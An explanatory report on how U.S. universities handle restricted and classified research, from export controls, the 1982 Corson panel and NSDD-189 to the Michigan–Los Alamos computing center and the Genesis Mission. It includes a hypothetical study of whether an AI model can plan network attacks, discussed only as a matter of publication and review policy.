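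Suppose a laboratory is developing a heat-resistant coating for aircraft engines, and one of its doctoral students is from India. While the laboratory is free to publish, the student can work on every part of the project. If the sponsor then adds a requirement for its written approval before publication, and the university signs, the project loses the exemption, even if the sponsor approves every paper. If the coating is on a control list, the university may need a license before the student can see the data, and it will have to track who enters the laboratory and who can open the files.

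The same sentence would cause fewer problems for a project on bird migration, which probably involves no controlled technology. The sponsor could still block a paper, but the student would not need a license.

Research offices therefore read much more than the contract. Stanford University's *Export Controls*, a checklist for its staff, covers calls for proposals, award notices and nondisclosure agreements. Staff use it to check, among other things, whether a document requires compliance with export control law. The university has to obey that law anyway, so the item is probably there because such a clause can be a sign that the sponsor plans to supply controlled information or expects the results to be controlled.

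### The 1982 report and its "gray areas"

The idea of exempting fundamental research came out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that Soviet scientists were picking up militarily useful technology from American conferences and laboratories. In August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense departments threatened export penalties to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego, according to Pierce.

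The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had meanwhile sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the loss of technology to the Soviet Union was substantial and serious. But officials had shown the panel no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss. The panel was confident that legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm.

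This evidence was weaker than it may sound, because the panel relied on the government for its cases and a loss through an open conference would be hard to document. The panel acknowledged that Soviet efforts to collect scientific information had grown and that a large amount had "no doubt" passed through open communication.

The panel argued more broadly that the United States stayed ahead by doing better science, which it called "security by accomplishment". Scientists work faster when they know what others have done, and outside critics catch mistakes. The panel's main example was the transistor. Its developers shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, which helped the United States dominate electronics and computing.

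The panel was more worried about know-how, the practical skill of making something work. It thought that people rarely passed on this skill in writing, so it saw long visits by foreigners as a greater danger than journal articles. A published paper might explain the physics of a microchip but not how to manufacture it, which a foreign visitor could learn over months in the laboratory.

It recommended no restrictions on any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

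- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source of information about it, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

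Research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification fell into what the panel called "gray areas". The National Academies proposed written agreements for this research, with two main restrictions. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project, but not from entering university buildings or taking classes. It could also ask to receive certain manuscripts when they were submitted to a journal, and would then have 60 days to request changes. The university would keep the right to publish, although the government could still classify the research. The panel advised against using export controls in gray areas, and it wanted agencies to regularly count the restrictions they imposed.

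One member, Harold Shapiro, then president of the University of Michigan, agreed with the recommendations. He added a comment that the report took current defense policy for granted, including the government's general attitude to secrecy, and that this policy was open to question.

### The NSA and cryptography papers

Cryptography, the science of making codes, already had a trial review like the one proposed for gray areas. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had done most of the work in the field, but in the 1970s university researchers began to make major advances too.

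In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them in any legal case. In the same period the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The government withdrew the order after public protests (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

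The government's legal position was also doubtful. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas about cryptography. Their memorandum was not binding, but it gave the NSA a reason to look for a voluntary arrangement.

At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up a study group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary experiment. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any changes it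 wanted as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. They would not have to follow the advice they received.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems, and he feared that voluntary review would be a step toward compulsory review.

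By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It had security concerns about only two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect, that the agency had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Review had not become compulsory, as Davida had feared it would.

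Pierce had judged the experiment a failure in 1984, quoting a description of it as "all but officially ignored". That seems too harsh, since Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers were a sizable share. Some may have come from places such as MIT, which already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA. But Pierce was right that voluntary review could not let the NSA see every paper before publication, which was what it most wanted.

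The agency had good reasons for wanting this. Some of its coding machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and it was designing others for use until 2030, so a single discovery could undermine equipment that would take decades to replace. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past it. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, presumably because outsiders would already have copies by the time it objected.

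The NSA's interests as a codebreaker differed from those of the country as a whole. Banks and other businesses needed strong codes to protect themselves from fraud, and too much secrecy about cryptography could leave the economy exposed.

Researchers who took federal grants had less choice. In 1980 the National Science Foundation awarded a grant to Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of a widely used code system, on the condition that he hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while the foundation reviewed them. When his colleague Ronald Rivest applied for a similar grant, MIT objected to this wording and negotiated different terms. MIT was willing to show the NSA its papers, but not to promise in advance to delay them.

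The 1982 panel doubted that the same kind of review would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen active researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the NSA had the expertise to assess their work. In a larger field, an agency would struggle to read all the papers, let alone judge which were dangerous.

### The 1985 directive

President Ronald Reagan set the general policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

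The directive sets a policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The 1982 panel had proposed a middle category between open and classified research, with its own review periods and limits on foreigners. Reagan's directive has no such category. This was a clear gain for universities, because agencies could no longer present restrictions short of classification as a reasonable compromise.

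The exception for statutes was less favorable to them because it left room for export controls, which rest on statutes and which the panel had wanted to keep out of gray areas. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article written soon afterward, also found a loophole in the directive and in the memorandum that accompanied it to Cabinet officers, but reported that the academic community had greeted the announcement with relief.

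Harvard was among those relieved by the directive. It received about $120 million a year from government contracts, around a fifth of its operating budget. Only a small share of the work was for the Pentagon, but agencies had proposed limits on publication in many contracts unrelated to defense. In The Harvard Crimson's *US Reverses Policy on Research Rules* (1985), John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president, said the directive "seems to say the restrictions are over".

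That turned out to be optimistic. In the late 1990s Congress moved all satellites, including those built for research, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter ones. In a 2001 handout, COGR, an association of research universities, described the problems this caused while insisting that NSDD-189 had not been revoked. Both points were correct, since the directive had never protected universities from an act of Congress. COGR also wrongly credited the directive with excluding university research from export controls. That exclusion comes from the export regulations.

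The directive has lasted through several changes of administration. In 2008 the Pentagon's head of acquisition sent the military services a memorandum about it, *Contracted Fundamental Research*. The Association of American Universities welcomed the memorandum in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Stanford still based its guidance on the directive in its May 2025 update. But NSDD-189 is a presidential policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress.

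Universities do not always quote the definition accurately. The original covers research whose results scientists "ordinarily" publish, but Stanford's version refers to research "where the resulting information is to be shared broadly". Stanford's wording depends on what a particular team intends to do, while the original also depends on what is normal in the field. The difference could matter in AI, where a university team may intend to publish the kind of work that companies usually keep to themselves.

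### What four universities allow

The directive limits what federal agencies can demand, but a university can still accept or refuse classified work. In *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, an appendix to the 1982 report, former MIT president James Killian (1982) wrote that practically all universities had banned secret work from their campuses after the war. He seems to have been thinking mainly of places like MIT, because Stanford and Michigan both had classified projects on campus well into the 1960s. University policies on classified work still differ a good deal.

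| University | Classified or secret research on campus | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Refused, apart from limited access to controlled information that is peripheral to a project | The faculty senate sets the policy, and the dean of research can approve longer publication delays |
| MIT | Kept off campus; restrictive clauses accepted only in rare cases | The provost, in consultation with a faculty committee |
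| Chicago | A general commitment to "unrestricted dissemination of information" | A research office checks agreements against university policy and signs them |
| Michigan | Allowed, under the regents' 1987 policy, if the purpose is "clearly in the public interest" | A committee with security clearances decides questions of security |

Stanford has the most exact rules. Its faculty senate adopted them in April 1969, the month students occupied the university's Applied Electronics Laboratory. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, defines a project as secret if any part of the funding agreement cannot be freely published, if a sponsor is likely to delay publication by more than 90 days, or if the project depends on confidential data so central that a researcher without access could not participate fully. The university must be free to reveal that a contract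 exists, who is paying and what the research is about, much as Michigan's 1968 rules required.

Michigan regained its clearance in 2019 for two engineering projects based on classified information. Stanford's condition about confidential data would probably rule out both projects. Even if the results could be published, that would not be enough at Stanford if a student without a clearance could not understand how the team had reached them.

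MIT reconsidered its policy after the attacks of September 2001. *In the Public Interest* (2002), written by an MIT panel, recommended that nobody do classified research on campus and that no student should need a clearance for a thesis. The panel warned that classified work would "create two separate classes of individuals on campus", according to MIT News. MIT could take this position more easily than most universities because it had Lincoln Laboratory nearby, and the panel wanted such facilities to continue. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* applies the same principle to other restrictive clauses, with rare exceptions.

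The University of Chicago's *Patent Policy* lists "complete freedom of research" among the university's basic policies. According to the university's *Authorized Signature*, the trustees have authorized senior staff in the research administration office to sign awards, and a signature certifies that the agreement conforms to university policy. Individual professors are responsible for knowing about any restrictions on the data they use. The important decisions are therefore made through routine paperwork, which is efficient but gives the rest of the faculty little chance to notice an unusual contract.

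Other public universities give individual officials more discretion. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the vice chancellor for research can accept a classified contract as an exception to its openness policy. The University of California has no system-wide ban on classified agreements and lets each campus's chancellor develop local rules.

Secrecy is a particular problem for students, who must finish a thesis to get a degree. Stanford does not accept secret theses, and its professors may not put a student on a project if a long publication delay could hold up the student's thesis. Secret work also cannot count toward a professor's promotion unless the faculty's entire advisory board can examine it, so young scientists have a practical reason to avoid such work.

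MIT is slightly more flexible. Its students are supposed to write theses that include only findings they can share publicly, but a government sponsor may require a security review. If the agency refuses immediate release, the university can still accept the thesis and hold it back for up to 90 days, according to MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation*.

Whether foreign students can take part in a research project depends mostly on the terms of the contract. Stanford will not accept export-controlled information for fundamental research if the resulting limits on access would put a foreign member of the group at a disadvantage, according to its *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy*. Wisconsin's policy is that the university should not single out foreign students and scholars for restrictions. A university that accepts classified work cannot fully follow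 such a policy, because federal rules allow non-citizens only limited access. It can try to make sure that students have other projects. The University of Louisville makes department heads responsible for seeing that classified or sensitive research does not delay students' degrees.

### Newer security rules

Recent federal rules deal less with what researchers publish and more with who they work with and how they store data. McKenzie reported in *Annual defense law includes research security measures* that President Trump signed the law in December 2025. "Research security" usually means checking researchers' foreign jobs, funding and partners. A project that follows every publication rule can still lose its funding because a professor didn't disclose a post at a foreign university.

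In November 2025 the Defense Department also began to phase in CMMC, a program that certifies its contractors' cybersecurity. A contractor that handles controlled unclassified information generally has to meet 110 security requirements, on matters such as passwords, access records and encryption. Purely fundamental research with no protected information should be largely unaffected. For other projects, a university will often need a separate computing system, because campus networks are designed to make sharing easy.

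This makes a single restrictive clause more expensive to accept. In 1985 a university that agreed to protect a sponsor's data might have bought a locked filing cabinet. Now it may have to pay for secure computers, staff to run them and an outside assessment. Large universities can spread the expense over many contracts, but small ones may have to turn down the work.

Security officials can reply that foreign intelligence services steal from badly protected computers whether or not the information is classified. Even the 1982 panel expected campuses to become more attractive targets as they moved into applied research. Universities' strongest objection is therefore to agencies putting the label on material that does not need it, not to the protection of sensitive files. The panel proposed that agencies count their restrictions, which would have helped show how often this happens.

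### An AI project put through the tests

Suppose a defense agency asks a university team to find out whether an AI model can plan attacks on computer networks. The team, which includes a foreign doctoral student, plans to run an openly available model on its own computers, test it on a simulated network and publish the results.

The agency would first decide whether to classify the project. It would have little reason to do so if the team used only public information, but it might if it gave the team a plan of a real military network or intelligence about how a foreign government attacks such networks. The team might avoid classification by building an imitation network from public sources, while the agency ran the same tests on the real one in a secure building.

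Restricted Data could come up in a study of whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, though not in a study of computer attacks. A correct design that a model pieced together from public sources might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. The case of *The Progressive* suggests that having used only public sources would not be a safe defense. A sensible team would arrange the test with the Department of Energy in advance or avoid the subject.

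The publication clause would probably cause the most trouble. Defense contracts have long included a standard clause that forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without approval. The clause exempts projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. The team would need that determination before the university signed. Stanford could let the agency read the paper and comment for up to 90 days, but could not give it a veto. Michigan might have more room to accept restrictions, though the student could then lose access to the work.

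The agency might also send the team a list of software flaws in the agency's systems, marked as controlled unclassified information. The team would have to keep the list on a secure computer and out of the paper. If the contract applied the same label to the team's results, the whole project would have to move to secure computers, and the team would find it hard to keep calling the work fundamental research.

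Finally, the research office would check the export rules. If the project still counted as fundamental research, the student could normally share in the results. But the exemption does not automatically cover everything used in a project, such as a controlled hacking tool supplied by the agency. The office would also have to watch for rule changes, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make an AI company withdraw two models.

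A project can pass all five tests and still produce something dangerous. The 1982 panel's conditions for a gray area help in judging such a project, with today's rivals in place of the Soviet Union. AI is developing rapidly, an automated attack on a network has an obvious military use, and transferring it might well give a rival a near-term advantage. But the United States is not the only source if anyone can download the model and test it. By the panel's reasoning, restricting a paper that reported only how often the attacks succeeded would achieve little.

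The instructions and software that made the attacks succeed are closer to what the panel called know-how. The panel believed publication was not the main danger because know-how passed slowly from person to person, but a stranger can copy a working program in seconds. Security officials therefore have a stronger case for reviewing this material early than they had for most of the science of 1982. The NSA's complaint about seeing papers too late is also stronger when researchers post them online before journal review.

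Compulsory review would still run into the problem the panel saw outside cryptography. There are far more than a few dozen AI researchers, and no agency could read all their papers as carefully as the NSA read 46. A voluntary arrangement for the small number of projects on dangerous capabilities would be more practical. The team could send its paper to the agency, publish the success rates and withhold the attack software, without giving anyone a veto.

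## The computing center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos

The University of Michigan plans to build two computing centers on one site in Ypsilanti Township, southeast of its Ann Arbor campus. Faculty and students would use the smaller one for research they can publish. Los Alamos National Laboratory would use the larger one, mostly for classified work. The project would cost about $1.25 billion, including $450 million for a first phase that should open in the fall of 2031.

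### From a research contract to a construction vote

Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project, described its origins in the University of Michigan's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility* (2026). Los Alamos needed more computers and more scientists to work with them, so it began looking for a partner. It considered several universities and states before choosing Michigan, whose researchers had published nearly 2,000 papers with Los Alamos scientists since 1973.

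In 2024 the two institutions agreed on a five-year, $15 million research contract. It covers AI and computer modeling for problems such as fusion energy, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (2024). Rohde adds that the contract pays for research on turbulent plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. The results could be useful for power plants, astronomy and modeling nuclear weapons.

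That October the regents approved the purchase of 20 acres on Textile Road for a computing center. The university and the laboratory announced the project in December 2024, and committees of the state legislature approved a $100 million grant the same month. The University of Michigan's *Legislative support bolsters U-M, Los Alamos computing facility* (2024) disclosed that one center would do classified federal research on subjects including national security and AI.

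In June 2025 the regents approved the purchase of another 124 acres for up to $8.1 million, according to WXYZ's *University of Michigan to build AI research facilities in Ypsilanti Township*. The university had told the state that the project would occupy 20 acres, so critics accused it of a bait and switch. Domenico Grasso, then the university's president, replied that the project had not grown. The university needed some of the extra land for an electrical substation, because the separate six-acre lot it had planned to use turned out to be unsuitable. Much of the rest would be a buffer, since the university now promises to keep about 80% of the 124 acres green.

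In January 2026 Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told visitors at an open house that nuclear weapons research would be a big part of the center's mission. Defense Daily's *Proposed UMich Data Center Would Support Los Alamos Nuclear Weapons Research*, citing the student newspaper, reported that this included research on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

Township leaders had asked the university to consider Willow Run, the old bomber plant where it once ran a weapons laboratory. The university studied the site at length but decided that the contaminated ground and complicated property rights made it impractical. In June 2026 the township board voted to oppose the project outright. The university chose Textile Road in August, and on November 19 the regents voted 7–1 to go ahead. Their vote allowed the university to seek bids and approve construction contracts, according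 to WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing*.

### Who would pay

In December 2024 the governor's office divided the cost among the university ($850 million), Los Alamos ($300 million) and the state ($100 million) (State of Michigan, *Governor Whitmer Announces More Than 600 New Jobs*, 2024). The University of Michigan gives the same totals on its Q&A page about the project. The university plans to contribute $220 million directly and to "facilitate the financing of $630 million". According to the page, Los Alamos will contribute its $300 million "under an agreement".

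Grasso contradicted this in a letter of October 8, 2026, to Debbie Dingell, who represents the area in Congress. He wrote that the laboratory had committed no funds. According to an MLive article reprinted on VoteWiser's *Debbie Dingell* page, he said federal money could arrive only after the building was substantially complete and Congress had appropriated funds for that specific purpose. The university would pay for any cost overruns. So far the laboratory has only helped pay for early design work, through what Grasso called "indirect funding".

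After the vote, a laboratory spokesperson confirmed to Giella that the classified center was not in the NNSA's budget plans for future years (*Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, 2026).

The $300 million is therefore best understood as money the parties hope for. This is not necessarily improper, since a federal laboratory can hardly guarantee money that Congress has not provided. But the phrase "will directly contribute" is misleading, and it was still on the university's page after a town hall on October 1.

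The university would take most of the financial risk. If Congress did not provide the $300 million and the full project still went ahead, the university's share would rise from $850 million to $1.15 billion. The state's $100 million could also fall through. Michigan News Source reported that the state could not sign a grant agreement until the university had settled on a site, and that Jimmie Wilson, the state representative for Ypsilanti, wanted to cancel the grant. Building in phases limits the risk, because the university could stop after spending $450 million.

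The $630 million would presumably be borrowed and repaid at least partly from the laboratory's rent. FOX 2 Detroit's *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback* describes Los Alamos as a future tenant. But neither party has announced a lease, so it is impossible to tell whether the rent would cover the debt.

Rohde argues that this spending will "dwarf" the university's investment in all its other research, which was $699 million in fiscal 2025. This is an exaggeration, because it compares the cost of a multi-year project with one year of research spending. Over about four years of construction, $850 million would come to a little over $210 million a year, which is still a very large sum for a building that the university's own researchers would mostly not use.

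### Who would own it and who would use it

At Los Alamos, the government owns the laboratory and a company partly owned by the University of California runs it. Under the Michigan plan, the university would instead finance, build and own the facility, and a government laboratory would be its main user. Michigan would not manage the research in most of the building, whereas Stanford manages the national laboratory on its land.

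The only signed document the parties have described for the facility is a memorandum of understanding. Grasso told Dingell that it describes the proposed collaboration but "does not authorize any work or create any performance obligations". Funding and any other binding terms would require separate agreements. The memorandum does not appear to be public, and Dingell was still asking for a copy in October.

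Santa Ono, the university's previous president, signed the agreement on November 25, 2024, and Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, signed it on November 26, 2025, according to Grasso. If the second date is right, the university promoted the partnership for almost a year before the laboratory formally signed. But 2025 may be a mistake for 2024, since a signature one day after Ono's would make more sense.

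People also give different figures for the laboratory's share, mostly because some measure floor space and others measure capacity. Rohde puts it at 85% of the floor space. The university plans 240,000 square feet for the laboratory and about 50,000 for its own researchers, which would give the laboratory 83%. The usual figure of 90% refers to capacity, as in Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). At full size the center would draw 100 megawatts, so the university's tenth would be about 10 megawatts.

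Jay Coghlan, who directs the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, claimed in WEMU's *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear arms race* (2026) that the laboratory would get ten times the university's capacity and floor space. He is roughly right about capacity, but the laboratory would have less than five times the floor space.

The published construction costs also differ. Allnutt (2026), in *'We don't want your community benefits'*, reported that the regents had approved up to $785 million, while WEMU reported $450 million for the first phase. The $450 million is probably part of the $785 million.

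| What the figure describes | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos's share of floor space | 85% | Rohde |
| The same | 83% | Calculated from the plans of the University of Michigan |
| Los Alamos's share of capacity | 90% | Michigan Public |
| Los Alamos's contribution | $300 million | State of Michigan and University of Michigan |
| The same | No funds committed | Grasso's October letter, in VoteWiser |
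| Construction costs approved | Up to $785 million | Allnutt |
| First phase | $450 million | WEMU |
| Opening | 2030 | University of Michigan |
| The same | Fall 2031 | WEMU |

The later opening date is the one given at the time of the vote.

### What Los Alamos would compute

The United States does not carry out live nuclear tests, so its weapons laboratories combine physical experiments with computer simulations to find out how a weapon would behave. A simulation can follow processes that last a tiny fraction of a second, or predict how materials change as a warhead ages. The government uses the results to maintain about 3,700 nuclear weapons, according to Truthout's *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research*.

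The university usually describes the laboratory's weapons work as keeping the existing stockpile safe and reliable. It also cites the laboratory's research on wildfires, disease and the power grid. The center would not make weapons or hold nuclear material.

In a joint letter to Dingell in July, Grasso (2026) and Mason described the center's purpose more broadly, writing that its research could serve the laboratory's core mission of "providing nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military". Those "options" could include new weapons as well as old ones. Los Alamos officials have also confirmed that they would use the computers to support producing plutonium pits elsewhere, as Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* reported.

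A simulation that shows whether a 40-year-old warhead still works can prevent a live test, which many people who dislike nuclear weapons would welcome. But much the same software and computers can help design a new warhead. The university is right that nobody will produce weapons in the township, but that doesn't settle whether scientists will help design them there.

Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Truthout that there was nothing unusual about a university collaborating with a nuclear weapons laboratory. He found the level of secrecy unusual and thought it suggested a more aggressive focus on weapons than openly published science would.

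### What the university would know, and what it could stop

University officials have conceded that they will mostly not know what the laboratory is doing in its center, according to Rohde. Some of them could in principle be told. Grasso told Congress that he held a Top Secret clearance (Grasso 2026, *Testimony of Domenico Grasso*), and the regents have a committee that requires such clearances. But officials would also have to need the information for their jobs, and as the laboratory's landlords they seem unlikely to need the results of its warhead simulations.

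Rohde argues that the center is therefore likely to have less university oversight than Willow Run did, and the claim holds under the current plan. A committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the work at Willow Run. At the new center, Los Alamos would employ the researchers on its side, and the NNSA would set their mission. The university has announced nothing that would let it review a classified project or turn one down.

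The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the faculty committee that later screened Willow Run's proposals approved almost all of them. But the prospect of review made some managers more careful about what they proposed, and a tenant would not have that reason to be careful.

The regents' public-interest test for classified research probably would not help either, because it governs the university's own research and would not cover the laboratory's programs unless the lease required it.

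The university could still use the lease to limit what the laboratory may do in the building, or to require that a cleared regent be allowed to review the work, much as Arizona's regents do with their own university contracts. The NNSA might refuse such terms. The university has the best chance of getting them before it builds, because afterward it would own an expensive secure building with only one likely tenant. The regents gave up Willow Run at little cost, but a break with Los Alamos could leave them with hundreds of millions of dollars of debt.

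The university would have ordinary control over the smaller center. Researchers from many fields could propose projects for it, and the university describes their work as basic and applied research whose results "are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". This is almost the wording of President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research. If the university keeps to this description, foreign students should be able to take part in most projects there. A professor who works with the laboratory at both centers could have more difficulty, since ideas from the classified center might not be publishable in work done at the open one.

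### Why the university wants the center

Grasso told the regents that the university's computers could no longer meet the demands of modern research, and compared them to rotary-dial phones. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the university, told FOX 2 Detroit that a shortage of computing power was confining his laboratory's AI research to brain tumors, and that with more computing power the laboratory could work on all cancers. According to the university, an AI tool developed there for examining tissue during brain surgery has already reduced the share of patients with leftover tumor from 1 in 4 to 1 in 25.

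This is good evidence that computing is useful in medicine, but Michigan developed the tool without the new center. It is harder to explain why the university needs Los Alamos to get more computers. If costs were proportional to capacity, the university's tenth of the project would cost $125 million, well below the $220 million it plans to contribute directly. They aren't strictly proportional, since even a small center needs land, cooling and a power connection, but the university could probably still build a useful center of its own for $220 million.

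The university's better argument is that it wants the laboratory's people as well as the machines. Los Alamos plans to open a satellite campus in Ann Arbor, and the two institutions already share staff through joint appointments. The first joint professorship is for research on making the power grid more resilient. Ceccio told Truthout that the laboratory's scientists are at the "bleeding edge" of high-performance computing and that the two sides advance the field together. The laboratory already manages about $40 million in research contracts with the university, and that amount could grow if several hundred Los Alamos scientists worked near Michigan's professors.

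The project should create more than 200 permanent research jobs, which the state expected to pay nearly $200,000 each, and 30 to 50 technical support jobs. Ceccio said that the laboratory would not move people from New Mexico to fill them. Some of the research jobs may be at the satellite campus in Ann Arbor rather than in the township.

Los Alamos would also gain a good deal. Rohde reports that the lab is running short of space and water for computing in New Mexico. It is expanding its facilities there for the next generation of machines, but Grasso and Mason wrote that it had neither finalized nor budgeted for its plans beyond that generation. The Michigan center would give the lab somewhere to put later machines without having to pay for the building first.

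Rohde is more worried about how the laboratory might influence the university's research. Fitch has described a "loop" in which national security spending supports basic science, which then feeds back into nuclear weapons. The university presents this exchange as a benefit, while Rohde fears that it will draw computing researchers toward problems that interest a weapons laboratory. Nobody can test this before the center exists, but the history of military grants at Michigan makes it plausible, especially while federal agencies that fund civilian science are losing money.

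### The township, Dingell and Brown

Much of the local opposition is to having any large computing center nearby. Residents worry about noise, electricity prices and water, and about a secure federal facility close to homes and a school. The university has promised to pay for a dedicated substation and to take no water from the Huron River. Ceccio estimated in February 2026 that the center could use up to 500,000 gallons of city water a day, and by November the university had raised its estimate to 650,000. According to Ceccio, the local water utility has much more than that to spare. The university is also considering cooling systems that would use less water.

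The township has also demanded that work stop until further studies show whether the site contains Native American burial grounds. The university says a preliminary search of records found no evidence of artifacts there.

Township officials also complained about security, calling the project a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk". Dingell (2026) repeated the phrase in a letter to the university and the laboratory. Grasso and Mason replied that the phrase, which sounds like an official federal rating, came from the township and not from any state or federal agency. The university tells residents that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialized federal sites rather than in university research settings, but its plans for this facility include classified research.

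Michigan's constitution gives public universities a degree of autonomy, so the township cannot block the project through zoning or by refusing permission to use the land. Public universities also pay no property tax. The university has offered $5 million over five years for community projects in the greater Ypsilanti area, and the township's attorney, Doug Winters, replied that the community was not for sale.

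Winters argues that the exemption should not apply when a federal laboratory would use 90% of a project. The university would probably answer, as Ceccio did at a town hall, that working with Los Alamos serves its own research and educational mission. A court would have to decide how far a university's purposes extend. The university could also note that the township had already zoned the land for light industry and once approved a large Amazon distribution center there. That approval weakens the objection to building on the site, though the decision to build the computing center was not the township's.

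Dingell came out against the project in September 2026. In a letter described in WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township welcomes Rep. Dingell's opposition to U-M/Los Alamos project* (2026), she called it a troubling example of a major project moving faster than "meaningful community engagement". She also said the roles of the university and the laboratory were still unclear. As a member of Congress, she has no vote on what the regents build, but Congress would have to approve the federal money.

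Paul Brown, not the 1970s regent of the same name, was the only regent to vote no. He wanted another site, in a community that would consent. In August he had said that forcing the project on the township looked "like environmental racism". According to Truthout, the township is 30% Black, and its income per person is $36,162, compared with $52,339 in Ann Arbor. The university says it first looked for a site on its own campus but found no adequate connection to high-voltage power lines.

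Brown objected to the place and the process, and choosing a town that wanted the center would have resolved that objection. Rohde objected to a university hosting classified weapons research at all, wherever the center was built.

### What the public learned, and when

The public has learned far more about this project before construction than Chicago residents knew about the wartime reactor, but the most important facts came out late. The university announced the classified center in December 2024, and Fitch described the extent of the weapons research 13 months later. Only in October 2026, about six weeks before the vote, did it become clear that the federal government had made no commitment.

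Outsiders had to press for some of this information. Dingell sent the university and the laboratory 21 questions in June 2026 and published the answers. Andy Melichar, a local advocate, used public records and freedom of information requests to collect documents about the project. At a town hall in September, he said that an "operating agreement" gave 90% of the facility to Los Alamos and 10% to the university. Ceccio confirmed the 90% figure.

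It is less clear what document Melichar meant. The laboratory says it has no obligations to the university concerning the center beyond the memorandum of understanding, so the "operating agreement" may be a draft or a loose name for the memorandum. Publishing the memorandum would settle this, and the parties would have little to lose if it is as general as Grasso says.

The regents also voted before the university had finished its environmental studies, which are expected to continue until March 2027. Until then, neither the regents nor residents will have a full account of the likely effects of putting the building on this site. Grasso had earlier explained that many details depended on choosing a site first. That was a fair reason for not having answers in July, but also a reason to wait for them before approving construction.

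### After the vote

Nearly 400 people attended a town hall against the project on the evening of the vote. According to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* (2026), Winters said the township might try to force a study of the possible burial ground and challenge the zoning exemption. The township has authorized legal action but does not appear to have filed suit by December 5.

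Opponents also hope for help from the state. In June, Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill to end the university's power to buy land and build on it regardless of local rules. Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson supports a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Winters told CBS Detroit that he expected it to pass (*University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing and data*). The university has always insisted that its project is not a data center, because it would serve research rather than commercial customers. Whether a moratorium would cover the project could depend on its wording. Even if it did, it might not delay the project much, since the university does not plan to start building until late 2027.

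## The Genesis Mission, which joins universities, national laboratories and AI companies

The Genesis Mission is a federal program in which hundreds of universities, national laboratories and companies use AI to speed up scientific research. It is much larger than the Michigan center, which would tie one university to one laboratory. President Donald Trump launched the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The department intends the university projects to be unclassified, so most restrictions on them concern foreign ties, trade secrets and data.

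### What the order requires

The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the secretary of energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that brings together federal supercomputers, AI models and scientific data. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission overall and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems for the mission, and 270 days, or until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department announced 26 problems in February, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026).

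The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that an executive order cannot create funding or legal powers. The mission therefore depends on Congress, other agencies and companies.

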